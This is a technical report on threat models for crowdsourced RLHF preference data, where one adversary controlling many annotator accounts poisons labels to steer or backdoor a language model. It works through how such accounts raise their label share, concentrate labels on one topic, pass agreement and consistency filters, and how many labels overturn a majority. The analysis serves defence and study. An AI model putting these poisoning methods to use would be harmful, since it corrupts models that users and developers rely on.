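# Threat models for crowdsourced RLHF data: genuine annotators and one adversary with many accounts

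## The platform, the annotators and the adversary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards the outputs that people say they prefer. It uses preference labels, each of which records one annotator's choice between two responses to the same prompt. A company needs many labels, so it usually collects them from a crowd. The crowd may be paid workers on a site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or ordinary chatbot users who click on the reply they like better. The platform can see their accounts but often knows very little about the people behind them.

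A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system and what that attacker can and cannot do. This one divides the accounts on the platform into two groups. Genuine annotators each use their own account and report their own judgement, however noisy. A single adversary controls all the other accounts and decides what each one submits, in order to steer or damage the trained model. Security researchers call posing as many separate participants a Sybil attack. The adversary can submit any labels, but it cannot read the model or alter the aggregation mechanism, which filters, weights and combines labels into a training signal.

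The adversary can do more under these assumptions than a first reading suggests, because of what happens to a label after someone submits it.

### From one label to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the pipeline into four steps. Annotators compare outputs, the platform aggregates their judgements, the aggregated judgements are used to train a reward model that can score any response, and the reward model guides the training of the language model. Few companies describe how they carry out these steps. Lambert notes in an introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. One of the fuller public accounts is therefore still *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues,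 2022), which describes early work at the AI company Anthropic.

In that project a worker typed a message to the model, saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one or, in a separate task about provoking bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The chat then continued, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The interface also asked how strong the preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest preference strength and treated the rest as binary, with equal weight. They spot-checked workers' writing, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, and banned a few who supplied very poor data. They did not filter workers by how often their choices matched anyone else's. When they later compared labels, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

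Other platforms filter differently. Coyne lists two common checks: whether annotators agree with each other, and whether they agree with answers the designers have supplied (here called a trusted set). Lambert describes data contracts with weekly deliveries, in which the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

The surviving labels train the reward model. Suppose a prompt x has two responses, y and z, and the reward model gives each a score r. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a probability:

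P(y beats z | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that an annotator picks y, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Now write w = 1 if the annotator picked y and w = −1 if the annotator picked z. In the notation of Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, training looks for the scores that minimise

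L(r) = − Σ log σ( w · (r(x, y) − r(x, z)) )

with the sum running over every label in the dataset. A label that fits the current scores adds little to this loss, and a label that contradicts them adds more. At a gap of 1 the two amounts are 0.31 and 1.31, and the contradicting label pulls on the gap 2.7 times as hard. Nothing in the formula refers to who the annotator was. A sincere minority opinion and a planted label enter it in exactly the same way.

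Finally the platform trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started from:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how far apart their response probabilities are, and a larger τ keeps the two models closer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It replaces the score r in the loss above with τ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), so the labels train the language model directly.

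The pipeline of Bai and colleagues first combines people's conflicting judgments in the loss function, without ever counting votes, so fitting the reward model is part of the aggregation mechanism. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) finds that in an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for every response, this amounts to something close to the Borda count. The Borda count ranks each option by how well it does on average against all the others.

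### The threat model in full

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Goal | To steer the trained model towards behaviour the adversary wants, or to damage it |
| Accounts held | k of the platform's n accounts, which the adversary created, bought or took over; genuine annotators hold the other n − k, one each |
| What it can write | Any label on any item its accounts receive, with full coordination between accounts |
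| What it can read | The prompts and responses its accounts see, its own labels, the outputs of the model as any user sees them, and anything the platform publishes about its methods |
| What lies outside its control | The platform's code, filters and weights; other people's labels; the training procedure; the model's parameters, gradients and internal scores, which it can neither change nor see |

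*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives a formal model of genuine annotators, in which each has a private reward function and answers according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to their own scores. To build a dataset, the platform can draw an annotator at random for each question. Two genuine annotators can therefore disagree indefinitely without either being wrong, and one annotator can contradict themselves when they score two responses almost equally. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotations express no settled preference at all, so an annotator can be genuine in this sense without having well-formed preferences. The division into genuine annotators and one adversary with many accounts also leaves out the strategic annotator, a real person with a single account who misreports to pull the result towards their own taste.

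Assuming a single adversary is also a simplification. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies several adversaries who poison different training stages without knowing each other's data, budgets or aims. In this report, all the people whom one party pays to label as instructed count together as one adversary.

The table leaves open whether accounts write prompts as well as labels. Kusaka and colleagues assume an annotator who can set the label w at will but cannot change the prompt or either response, and they call this "arguably the most realistic scenario". That seems right where a company hands out ready-made items, but it is wrong for chatbot users and for the pipeline of Bai and colleagues, in which workers wrote their own messages. Rando and Tramèr (2023) accordingly let their annotator-attacker supply prompts in *Universal Jailbreak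 Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*.

So the platform's design settles this part of the threat model. Lambert mentions a question, credited to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses. The question is motivated by sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter, but separating the two roles would also hinder an adversary. If the platform gave each prompt to another account at random, an adversary with 2% of the accounts would label the responses to only about 2% of its own prompts. Lambert points out that this separation makes multi-turn conversations impractical.

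Whether the platform or the annotator picks the items matters just as much. An adversary that must label whatever it is assigned spreads its labels over every subject on the platform. If it can choose items or write its own prompts, it can put all its labels on one subject.

### Altering, knowing and influencing the mechanism

The assumption that the adversary "cannot alter the aggregation mechanism" means only that it cannot change the code, the weights or anybody else's labels. It may still know the aggregation rule, and its own labels affect the result because they are aggregated with everyone else's.

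The assumption does exclude a corrupted platform. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a scenario from Entezami and colleagues in which the attacker has compromised the system that gathers the preferences. When a query concerns the attacker's chosen subject, the platform injects biased comparisons or flips the preferred answer. This attacker needs no accounts, so checking annotators would not stop it.

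The adversary can, however, learn the platform's rule, because platforms publish their methods. Bai and colleagues, for example, report that they did not filter on agreement. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) even treats annotators in general as strategic once they understand how the platform combines their answers.

How much an adversary gains from such knowledge depends on the rule. In federated learning, participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a defence that reduces the weight of participants whose updates are too similar. Identical fake hospitals got a weight of zero, and the shared model kept its accuracy (an AUC of 0.888, where 0.5 is guessing) even when the fakes made up 60% of the participants. But when each fake added its own random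 noise, the fakes looked less alike than the honest hospitals, which share a real clinical signal. An adversary who knew about the defence could choose a noise level that defeated it, without touching the server's code. Other rules in the same experiments still worked against the noisy fakes as long as the fakes were a minority. A preference label carries far less information than a model update, so the numbers won't transfer to RLHF. It is still sensible to assume that the adversary knows the rule, and to prefer rules that work even then.

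A useful mechanism has to depend on the labels, so it cannot avoid being influenced by the adversary. Besides affecting the final score, the adversary can affect which annotators pass a filter without altering the filter itself. For example, a platform might drop annotators who disagree too often with the majority, but it computes that majority from all the labels, including the adversary's. Twenty accounts that always vote together will agree with each other more than 20 genuine annotators will, and on items where the adversary's accounts outnumber the rest, the genuine annotators look like outliers.

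"Cannot read the model" means that the adversary has no white-box access and so sees no weights, gradients or reward scores. The adversary still sees responses, because an annotator has to read two of them to choose between them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) define their attacker the same way, as an ordinary user who picks the prompt and the feedback but can only use responses the model produces. They contrast this with the privileged attackers of earlier work, who could also write the responses.

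Responses also reveal something about the effect of past labels. In the last phase of the project at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly every week and gave the new versions to the same crowd. An adversary in that crowd could have looked for the effects of its labels from earlier weeks. It could also have practised on a surrogate model that it trained or downloaded to stand in for the one whose weights it couldn't read. If a company releases the weights of the model it is training, the assumption that the adversary can't read them fails.

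### Account share and label share

Account share is the fraction of all accounts that the adversary controls, and label share is the fraction of all labels that it writes. The loss function depends only on the labels.

Suppose an adversary controls 20 of a platform's 1,000 accounts. If each account may submit at most 50 labels and all of them reach that cap, the adversary writes 1,000 of the 50,000 labels, or 2%, which matches its share of the accounts. Without the cap, the adversary could submit 1,000 labels from each of its accounts. If the other 980 accounts still submitted 50 each, the adversary would write 20,000 of the 69,000 labels, or 29%, with the same 2% of the accounts.

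If the adversary has a fraction a of the accounts and each of them submits r times as many labels as a genuine account, its share of the labels is ar / (ar + 1 − a). To write half the dataset with 2% of the accounts, it would have to submit 49 times as many labels per account, or 2,450 each in this example. Somebody would presumably notice that, but it is less clear that anyone would notice 20 times as many, because some genuine annotators are heavy users too.

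Raising the adversary's share of labels from 2% to 29% is enough to reverse a fairly clear preference. Suppose 70% of the genuine labels on a pair favour response y, every label from the adversary's accounts favours z, and, for simplicity, the reward model fits this pair on its own. Without the adversary, the fitted score gap is log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85 in favour of y. At a 2% share, the gap shrinks to 0.78, which hardly matters. At 29%, y receives just under half of all labels, so the gap falls slightly below zero and the reward model scores z higher. A real reward model generalises across prompts, so the effect would also spread and dilute in ways this calculation ignores.

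An adversary with a small share of all labels can also have a large share of the labels on one subject. Suppose that on the capped platform, 980 of the 49,000 genuine labels (2%) concern one politician. If the platform assigns items at random, about 20 of the adversary's 1,000 labels will concern that politician. If accounts choose their own items, all 1,000 can, which would give the adversary just over half of the labels on that politician but still only 2% of the labels overall.

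Annotators contribute unequal amounts of data even without an adversary. In Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. An adversary who took over one of those accounts would have had twice the label share that 20 capped accounts provide in the example.

### The NIST taxonomy and the preference-data papers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

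The adversary with many accounts poisons the data at the training stage by inserting or modifying training examples. Model poisoning, where the attacker controls the parameters, is outside this threat model. In NIST's terms, steering the model is an integrity violation, and damaging it across the board is an availability breakdown. A third goal, specific to generative models, is enabling misuse, for instance by planting a backdoor phrase that later switches off the model's refusals. The goal affects how much data the adversary must poison. Vassilev and colleagues note that label flipping, a simple black-box method, may need a large percentage of poisoned samples when the aim is general damage.

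In NIST's taxonomy, the adversary has control over part of the training data and query access to the model, but no control over the model or its source code. The taxonomy also includes a "label limit" for attackers who can supply examples but not decide their labels. It doesn't include a term for a labels-only adversary, who can decide labels but not supply examples. The adversary's knowledge is closest to the black-box category, though an adversary that has studied the aggregation rule is gray-box, NIST's term for the range between black-box and white-box.

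Vassilev and colleagues name RLHF as a target for poisoning because it "may intentionally source data from a large number of human participants". But they don't include the number of identities an attacker holds among the attacker's capabilities, and they leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. Fake accounts fit neither category neatly, because they result from a failure of sign-up and identity checks but affect the training data.

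Papers on preference data state parts of the threat model explicitly. *GREAT* (2025) describes the mechanism most clearly. Its annotator-level adversary "cannot alter the RLHF configurations" but can edit prompts and flip preferences. Sanderson and colleagues assume the trainer follows a fixed procedure and does not react to the attack. Papers differ on whether the attacker reads other people's answers. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), which is about classification rather than preferences, assumes adversaries who see the items but ignore honest annotators' answers. Kusaka and colleagues give their attacker the whole labelled dataset. The table above uses the weaker attacker because a worker on a labelling site normally cannot see anyone else's choices.

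These papers measure the adversary's budget in labels rather than accounts. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lets the adversary flip a set number of labels, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also studies flips in a dataset that the platform has already collected. This attacker can look through the finished data and choose the most useful labels to reverse. An adversary with accounts can label only the items it is assigned, so it is weaker for the same number of labels. A defence that withstands any 1,000 flips therefore also withstands 1,000 bad labels on assigned items, but an attack that succeeds with 1,000 well-chosen flips may fail when the adversary cannot choose the items. The defence's guarantee also does not cover the uncapped platform, where the controlled accounts add 19,000 labels that would not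 otherwise exist.

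## What data on genuine annotators show

A platform needs some idea of how genuine annotators behave before it can recognise an adversary's accounts as unusual. Suppose it drops accounts that agree with the majority too rarely. Most of its genuine annotators match the majority on 80% of items. A few dissenters do the same on most subjects but match it only 20% of the time on politics, which makes up a third of their items, so their overall agreement is 60%. An adversary whose accounts vote like everyone else except on politics can produce the same 60%. A threshold of 50% would keep both the dissenters and the adversary, and a threshold of 70% would drop both.

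If a platform accepts a wide range of behaviour as genuine, an adversary is harder to detect, but narrowing that range excludes genuine annotators who merely disagree. The trade-off is worse the more genuine annotators vary, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers suggests that they vary a lot.

### Models of disagreement

In the simplest model, annotators are identical Bradley-Terry voters. They all score each response the same way and disagree only because their choices are partly random. If 70% of labels favour response y over z, each annotator had a 70% chance of picking y. But a crowd in which 70% of people always pick y and 30% always pick z would produce the same labels and the same fitted score gap of 0.85. The platform has to ask the same people twice to tell these crowds apart. Identical voters would repeat their choice 58% of the time (0.7²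 + 0.3²), while people with fixed tastes would always repeat it.

The Dawid-Skene model, from the late 1970s, lets annotators differ in reliability. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey, describe it as one of the most influential models in crowdsourcing. Each item has a true answer that nobody observes, and each annotator m has a table of error rates, A_m(j, k), which is the chance that they answer j when the truth is k. Given the truth, annotators make their errors independently:

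P(answers j₁, …, j_M | truth k) = A₁(j₁, k) × … × A_M(j_M, k)

The platform doesn't know the true answers or the annotators' error rates, so the standard algorithm alternates between estimating the answers from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those answers, until the estimates stop changing. With two options and a single accuracy p for each annotator, a vote has a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 at 70% and zero at 50%, so annotators who click at random don't affect the result.

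The independence assumption is the weak point if one person controls several accounts. Suppose five annotators, each right 70% of the time, all choose y. Starting from even odds, their independent votes put the odds that y is correct at 69 to 1. If one person controls all five accounts, the odds are only 2.3 to 1. The algorithm also estimates accuracy from agreement, so accounts that always agree can look more accurate than they are. Ibrahim and colleagues single out colluding annotators as a particular danger to methods that rely on independence.

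The assumption of a hidden truth also fails when there is no single right answer. If 60% of annotators like detailed responses and 40% like brief ones, the algorithm will probably treat the majority's taste as the truth, and the minority will look like people who are nearly always wrong. An annotator who matches this "truth" 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.2, so their vote for the brief response counts as strong evidence for the detailed one, which is worse than ignoring it. The independence assumption fails too, because the supposed truth doesn't explain why people who like brief responses agree with each other. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each annotator has their own accuracy, but it still assumes one correct ranking, so it has the same problem.

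Other models allow several groups, each with its own preferences. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, tested whether a platform could find such groups from votes alone. They simulated 15 users who compared attempts by a hopping robot. Eleven users cared about forward speed and four about height. The method calculates a weight for each user based on which users tend to vote together (using the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of their votes). A threshold near zero separated the two groups' weights. In a simulated crowd of 150, the method sorted users into two groups accurately enough that each group's combined labels were wrong at most about 1% of the time. Once the robot had learned to move forward fast and hop high, the groups stopped disagreeing and the method could no longer tell them apart.

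In 2014, Parisi and colleagues showed that the method's weights can expose a "cartel", a small group of users trying to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues adapted the method to find minorities by redefining a cartel as any minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's. That definition suits their purpose, but a platform using the method can't tell from the weights whether it has found an attack or an unpopular opinion. The experiments also required every user to label every item, which would be far too expensive on a large platform.

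### How stable are people's answers?

All these models assume that an annotator has a preference to report. As the previous section mentioned, Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this. Their paper, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, sorts annotations by how much they reveal about what a person values:

- Non-attitudes reveal nothing. The annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it.
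- Constructed preferences reveal a little. The annotator assembles a view on the spot from whatever stands out, and might assemble a different one tomorrow.
- Measurement artifacts come from the task itself, for example when someone misunderstands the scale.
- Genuine preferences reveal the most, although they too can be half-formed.

"Genuine" has a narrower meaning here than in the threat model.

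Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people contradict themselves, using two datasets in which the same person had rated similar items. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither analysis uses choices between pairs, because annotators in the better-known preference datasets rarely answer the same question twice.

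The clearest evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which someone scored the same response to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, largely by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Other readers might sort the cases differently. Because they looked only at contradictions, the figures don't measure what share of all labels are non-attitudes. Their broader count of 136 inconsistent pairs is weaker evidence, because the two responses differed in more than half of the pairs.

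PluriHarms examines three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at the maximum of 100 and rated a reworded version at zero. Carelessness may explain some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks.

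They recommend that platforms repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items and give less weight to people who often contradict themselves. This seems sensible for improving data quality, but it could increase an adversary's influence, because a script that always gives the same answer to the same item is perfectly consistent. In the earlier example, an adversary controls 20 of a platform's 1,000 accounts. If a consistency check removed half of the genuine annotators and none of the controlled accounts, the adversary's share of accounts would rise from 2% to 3.9%.

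### Does filtering remove noise or minority views?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how filtering affects judgements of harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They treat annotators with a ratio near 1 as inconsistent, because their ratings vary about as much within a theme as in a random set.

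Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) on 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's abstract, filtering also shifted the average rating by over 13 points, but in the analysis, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves gave equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, which is still a lot. In simulated panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

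It is unclear whether the filter removed noise. The measure compares ratings of *different* prompts, so someone who rates some questions about self-harm as dangerous and others as harmless scores as less consistent than someone who rates them all 90. The less consistent annotators were also much more lenient (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. Lenient people may instead judge case by case, which would mean that the filter removes their opinions. Careless clicking could also produce this pattern, since random answers average 50 and would look lenient on a set of mostly harmful prompts.

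Age, education, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove a recognisable social group. It could still remove people who share an opinion but not a demographic. A better test would show annotators the same prompts again, because people with real but lenient views should give roughly the same ratings both times. PluriHarms contains no such repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't test whether filtering produces a better reward model, which they list as an open question.

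### Careless workers

There are careless annotators too, and the usual entry requirements don't keep them out. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, with eight workers per post. They admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. In trials, 79.8% of labels matched the majority for their post under the best settings, but this fell to 74.6% and 71.0% in the first two production batches.

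The cause was a few prolific workers who were labelling without reading, at random or by a fixed rule. They had good approval rates because clients are often reluctant to reject work. Rizoiu and colleagues calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the others, flagged anyone below 25%, and had the posts they had labelled done again. Agreement in the two batches rose to 87% and 91%, though some of that increase is automatic, since removing people who disagree raises agreement. For later batches, the team admitted only workers with at least 20 earlier labels and at least 50% agreement.

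These thresholds catch some kinds of carelessness better than others. A worker who picks one of three labels at random will agree with the majority about a third of the time, which is enough to escape the 25% flag but not to qualify for later batches. Because 78% of posts in the final dataset are "neither", a worker who clicked "neither" every time would probably have passed both tests with a better score than many people who read the posts.

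Low agreement was reasonable evidence of carelessness here because workers were judging a Reddit user's view of Brexit, which the posts often made clear. If the platform had asked workers which of two posts they *preferred*, low agreement could equally have meant that they voted differently in the referendum.

However, the filtering probably removed a larger share of pro-Brexit posts than of any other kind. Rizoiu and colleagues discarded posts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed, because they considered them ambiguous. Pro-Brexit posts, the rarest kind, had the lowest agreement before this step (62%, against 76% for "neither"). A similar rule for preference labels would delete the comparisons on which people's values differ most.

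### Answers copied from a language model

An annotator can also paste each question into a chatbot and submit its answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used a large language model (LLM) for a summarising task. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than writing a summary, so the share may well differ for preference labels. Preference labels are also harder to check, because they contain no text whose style could reveal that a chatbot was used.

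Agreement is a poor guide to annotator quality when workers can copy from GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels shared more information with a human's labels than two human experts' labels shared with each other, so a worker who copies from GPT-4 can look like an excellent annotator. Several workers who each copy from it also break the independence assumption, even if they never planned to collude.

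In their solution, the platform also labels the items with an LLM. Among the comparisons on which the LLM prefers response A, people who read the responses will still choose B on some, and will tend to do so on the same ones. Someone who copies from the LLM chooses A on nearly all of them, so their answer matches a colleague's about as often when the two answers are to different comparisons as when they are to the same one. The score is the difference between those two rates of agreement, averaged over the LLM's possible answers. It is near zero for people who copy and for people who click at random.

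Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses, each labelled by two ordinary workers and two experts from the recruitment site Prolific. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The new method scored a real worker above a cheat 85% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The Dawid-Skene algorithm did so 68% of the time. In its worst tenth of simulated crowds, its figure was 41% or less, so it tended to rank cheats above real workers. The corresponding cutoff for the new method was about 77%.

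These results have large caveats. Real cheats may behave differently from simulated ones, and some real workers scored below the average simulated cheat. The method works best when the platform correctly guesses which LLM the cheats are using. The five models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old, and the approach depends on people agreeing in ways that an LLM doesn't reproduce. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees are also much weaker against someone who forms their own opinion and then blends it with the LLM's answer. They call this unrealistic for a worker trying to save effort, but an adversary might not mind the extra work.

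### A working classification

These studies suggest five kinds of genuine annotator. The table leaves out strategic annotators.

| Annotator | When the same item comes back | Agreement with the majority | Other trace in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Usually makes the same choice | High where one response is clearly better | Errors unrelated to other people's |
| Noisy | Often switches, especially on close pairs | Above chance, but lower | Does better on easy items than on hard ones |
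| Careless | Switches at random, or follows a fixed rule | Near chance, or high if the rule gives the common answer | Answers don't depend on the content |
| Automated | Mostly makes the same choice | Often high | Little agreement with people beyond what the LLM's own labels predict |
| Dissenting | Usually makes the same choice | Normal on most subjects, low on a few | Agrees with other dissenters on those few |

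One person can fit several rows, for example by labelling carefully in the morning and carelessly by the evening. The noisy row also covers a wide range of error rates. Chhan and colleagues cite an earlier study of human preference feedback that found error rates from 12% to 37% across people. Two annotators who each err independently on 37% of items will agree on only 53% of them, barely more than the 50% expected from coin flips.

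An adversary's accounts can look like careful annotators on most subjects and like dissenters on the one the adversary cares about. A trusted set helps against careless annotators but does little against these accounts, because the platform can only check responses to items that have a right answer.

To see any of these traces, the platform must also record which account submitted each label, show some items to the same person more than once, and show some items to several people. Chhan and colleagues note that public datasets of diverse preferences typically lack annotator identifiers. Where annotators write their own prompts, as in the project at Anthropic, each item normally has only one label, so there is no majority to compare it with unless the platform pays other people to label it too.

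## What can be proved about a coordinated minority

An adversary whose accounts pass for careful annotators or dissenters will get some of its labels through almost any filter. Researchers can still prove a limit on how far the adversary can move the result, by assuming that it controls a fixed number of accounts or labels and can use them however it likes.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose a fraction p of the genuine labels on a question favour answer A. The adversary writes a fraction e of all the labels on that question, and every one of them favours B. A's share of the labels is then p(1 − e), and A loses its majority once

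e > 1 − 0.5 / p

If 70% of genuine labels favour A, the adversary needs 28.6% of all labels to make A and B tie, but if only 55% do, it needs 9.1%. The adversary needs fewer labels in the second case because more genuine annotators already prefer B. An attacker who can change other people's labels needs half as many, because each change takes a label from A and gives one to B. Each row of the table gives the point at which the two answers tie.

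| Genuine labels favouring A | Labels to add per 100 genuine ones | Adversary's share after adding them | Genuine labels to flip per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 9.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 20 | 16.7% | 10 |
| 70% | 40 | 28.6% | 20 |
| 90% | 80 | 44.4% | 40 |
| 100% | 100 | 50% | 50 |

These are shares of the labels on one question, where the adversary's share can be far higher than its share of all labels. On the capped platform from the first section, the adversary writes 1,000 of the 50,000 labels, or 2%. If it puts them all on a topic that draws 4% of the 49,000 genuine labels (1,960), it holds 33.8% of the labels there, enough to overturn a genuine majority of 75%. If genuine annotators split 55 to 45, 197 labels would be enough, and four of the adversary's 20 accounts could write them.

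Experiments on reward models also show that the choice of labels matters more than the number. In *SAFER* (2025), flipping between 0.5% and 5% of labels at random had little effect, while flipping labels chosen for their relevance to safety damaged the model's safety judgements and, at some of these rates, barely changed its general chat scores. That attacker chose the labels using a reward model's internals, which the adversary here can't do, but this adversary can still identify questions about a politician by reading them.

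Random assignment prevents this concentration. It leaves the adversary with about 40 labels on the topic, give or take a dozen, enough to overturn only majorities of 51% or less. Individual items are also fairly safe if each gets several labels. With five labels per item, an adversary with 2% of the accounts writes a majority of the labels on about one item in 13,000. With one label per item, it decides 2% of the items, but those items are spread over every subject.

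The protection disappears if annotators can skip items freely, because an account could then skip every off-topic item and use its whole quota on the rest. To place 1,000 labels on the topic, the adversary's accounts would have to skip about 24,000 items, which a platform that counts skips would presumably notice.

### Corrupted labels and corrupted voters

Most proofs about poisoned preference data measure corruption by the number of bad labels rather than bad accounts. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who inspects the finished dataset and then changes up to a fraction ε of its entries. The attacker may change the labels, the behaviour that annotators compared, or both. The defence fits the reward model to the fraction 1 − ε of the data that the model explains best. To do this, it alternates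 between selecting the labels that best fit the current model and refitting the model to those labels, until the fit stops improving.

Mandal and colleagues bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, in a simplified setting where rewards are linear in known features. If the data cover all the relevant behaviour evenly, the shortfall is almost proportional to ε. Under weaker assumptions it grows with √ε or ε^(1/4). At ε = 2%, √ε is 0.14 and ε^(1/4) is 0.38, and the bounds multiply these by factors that grow with the size of the problem. The bounds are therefore more useful for understanding how damage scales than for predicting how much to expect. Some caution about the details also seems wise, because Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, criticised results in the 2024 version of this work as either suboptimal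 or resting on proofs with gaps.

Zhou and colleagues let their attacker inspect the data and change up to half of the labels, but not the responses. They also study platforms that flip some labels at random to protect annotators' privacy, and they prove that corruption does more harm after this noise is added than before. Suppose privacy software flips a quarter of all labels, so that a 70% majority among genuine annotators looks like 60%. If the software runs on annotators' own devices, an adversary with many accounts can switch it off and then needs 16.7% of the labels to overturn the majority. If the platform adds the noise after receiving the labels, the adversary still needs 28.6%.

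A different approach treats bad labels as rare outliers. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method named R³M, which gives every label its own correction term δ:

P(annotator picks y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z) + δ)

A large δ lets the model fit a label that contradicts its scores with less change to those scores, and a penalty of λ|δ| discourages it from doing so too often. Together they cap each label's pull on the scores at λ. In the first section's example, with a score gap of 1, a label that fits the scores pulls with a strength of 0.27 and a label that contradicts them pulls with 0.73. Setting λ = 0.5 reduces the 0.73 to 0.5.

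Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M recovers the true rewards if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. An adversary with a fixed share of the accounts breaks that condition. If it writes 2% of the labels, it writes 1,000 out of 50,000 and 20,000 out of a million, so the part of the error bound that depends on bad labels doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. If the adversary puts all its bad labels on one topic, they also won't be rare within that topic. R³M beat standard training in tests on simulated robots and a small language model, but the simulated annotators made mistakes, such as judging only by the latest events, and did not collude.

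An adversary who writes every label from k accounts and none from the others fits none of these models well. Mandal and colleagues' attacker, like the label-flipping attackers in the first section, can do more than this adversary with the same number of labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) comes closer, with an attacker who generates new preference data to steer a model towards a chosen policy. However, the paper treats the new labels as a single pool and does not model which account each came from.

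Corruption is better modelled by voter than by label, because the platform knows which account each label came from, and 50 odd labels from the same account may prove something that a single one can't. Modelling it by voter also leads to better guarantees. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) compares its voter-level method with earlier work that assumed the votes on each pair of items were either all corrupted or all genuine. If 2% of voters are adversarial and each pair gets 100 votes, 87% of pairs will contain at least one adversarial vote. A method that needs most pairs to be clean won't work in that case, even though 98% of the votes are genuine.

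All these papers assume that the attacker may do anything. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes them from research on annotators who misreport for their own benefit, which uses different methods.

### How Byzantine Spectral Ranking filters voters

Datar and colleagues ask how to rank a set of items from votes on pairs. Most voters follow the Bradley-Terry model with one shared set of scores. The rest are Byzantine voters, who can submit any votes and coordinate through a central adversary. The adversary knows the true scores, the pairs to be compared, the algorithm, and every genuine voter's votes.

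This is much more than the adversary in this threat model knows, so a guarantee against it also covers the weaker adversary. However, the stronger adversary can't choose what to vote on. The algorithm randomly assigns voters to pairs before anyone votes, so the adversary's share of the labels is about the same as its share of the accounts. The guarantee would not carry over to the uncapped platform, where 2% of the accounts wrote 29% of the labels.

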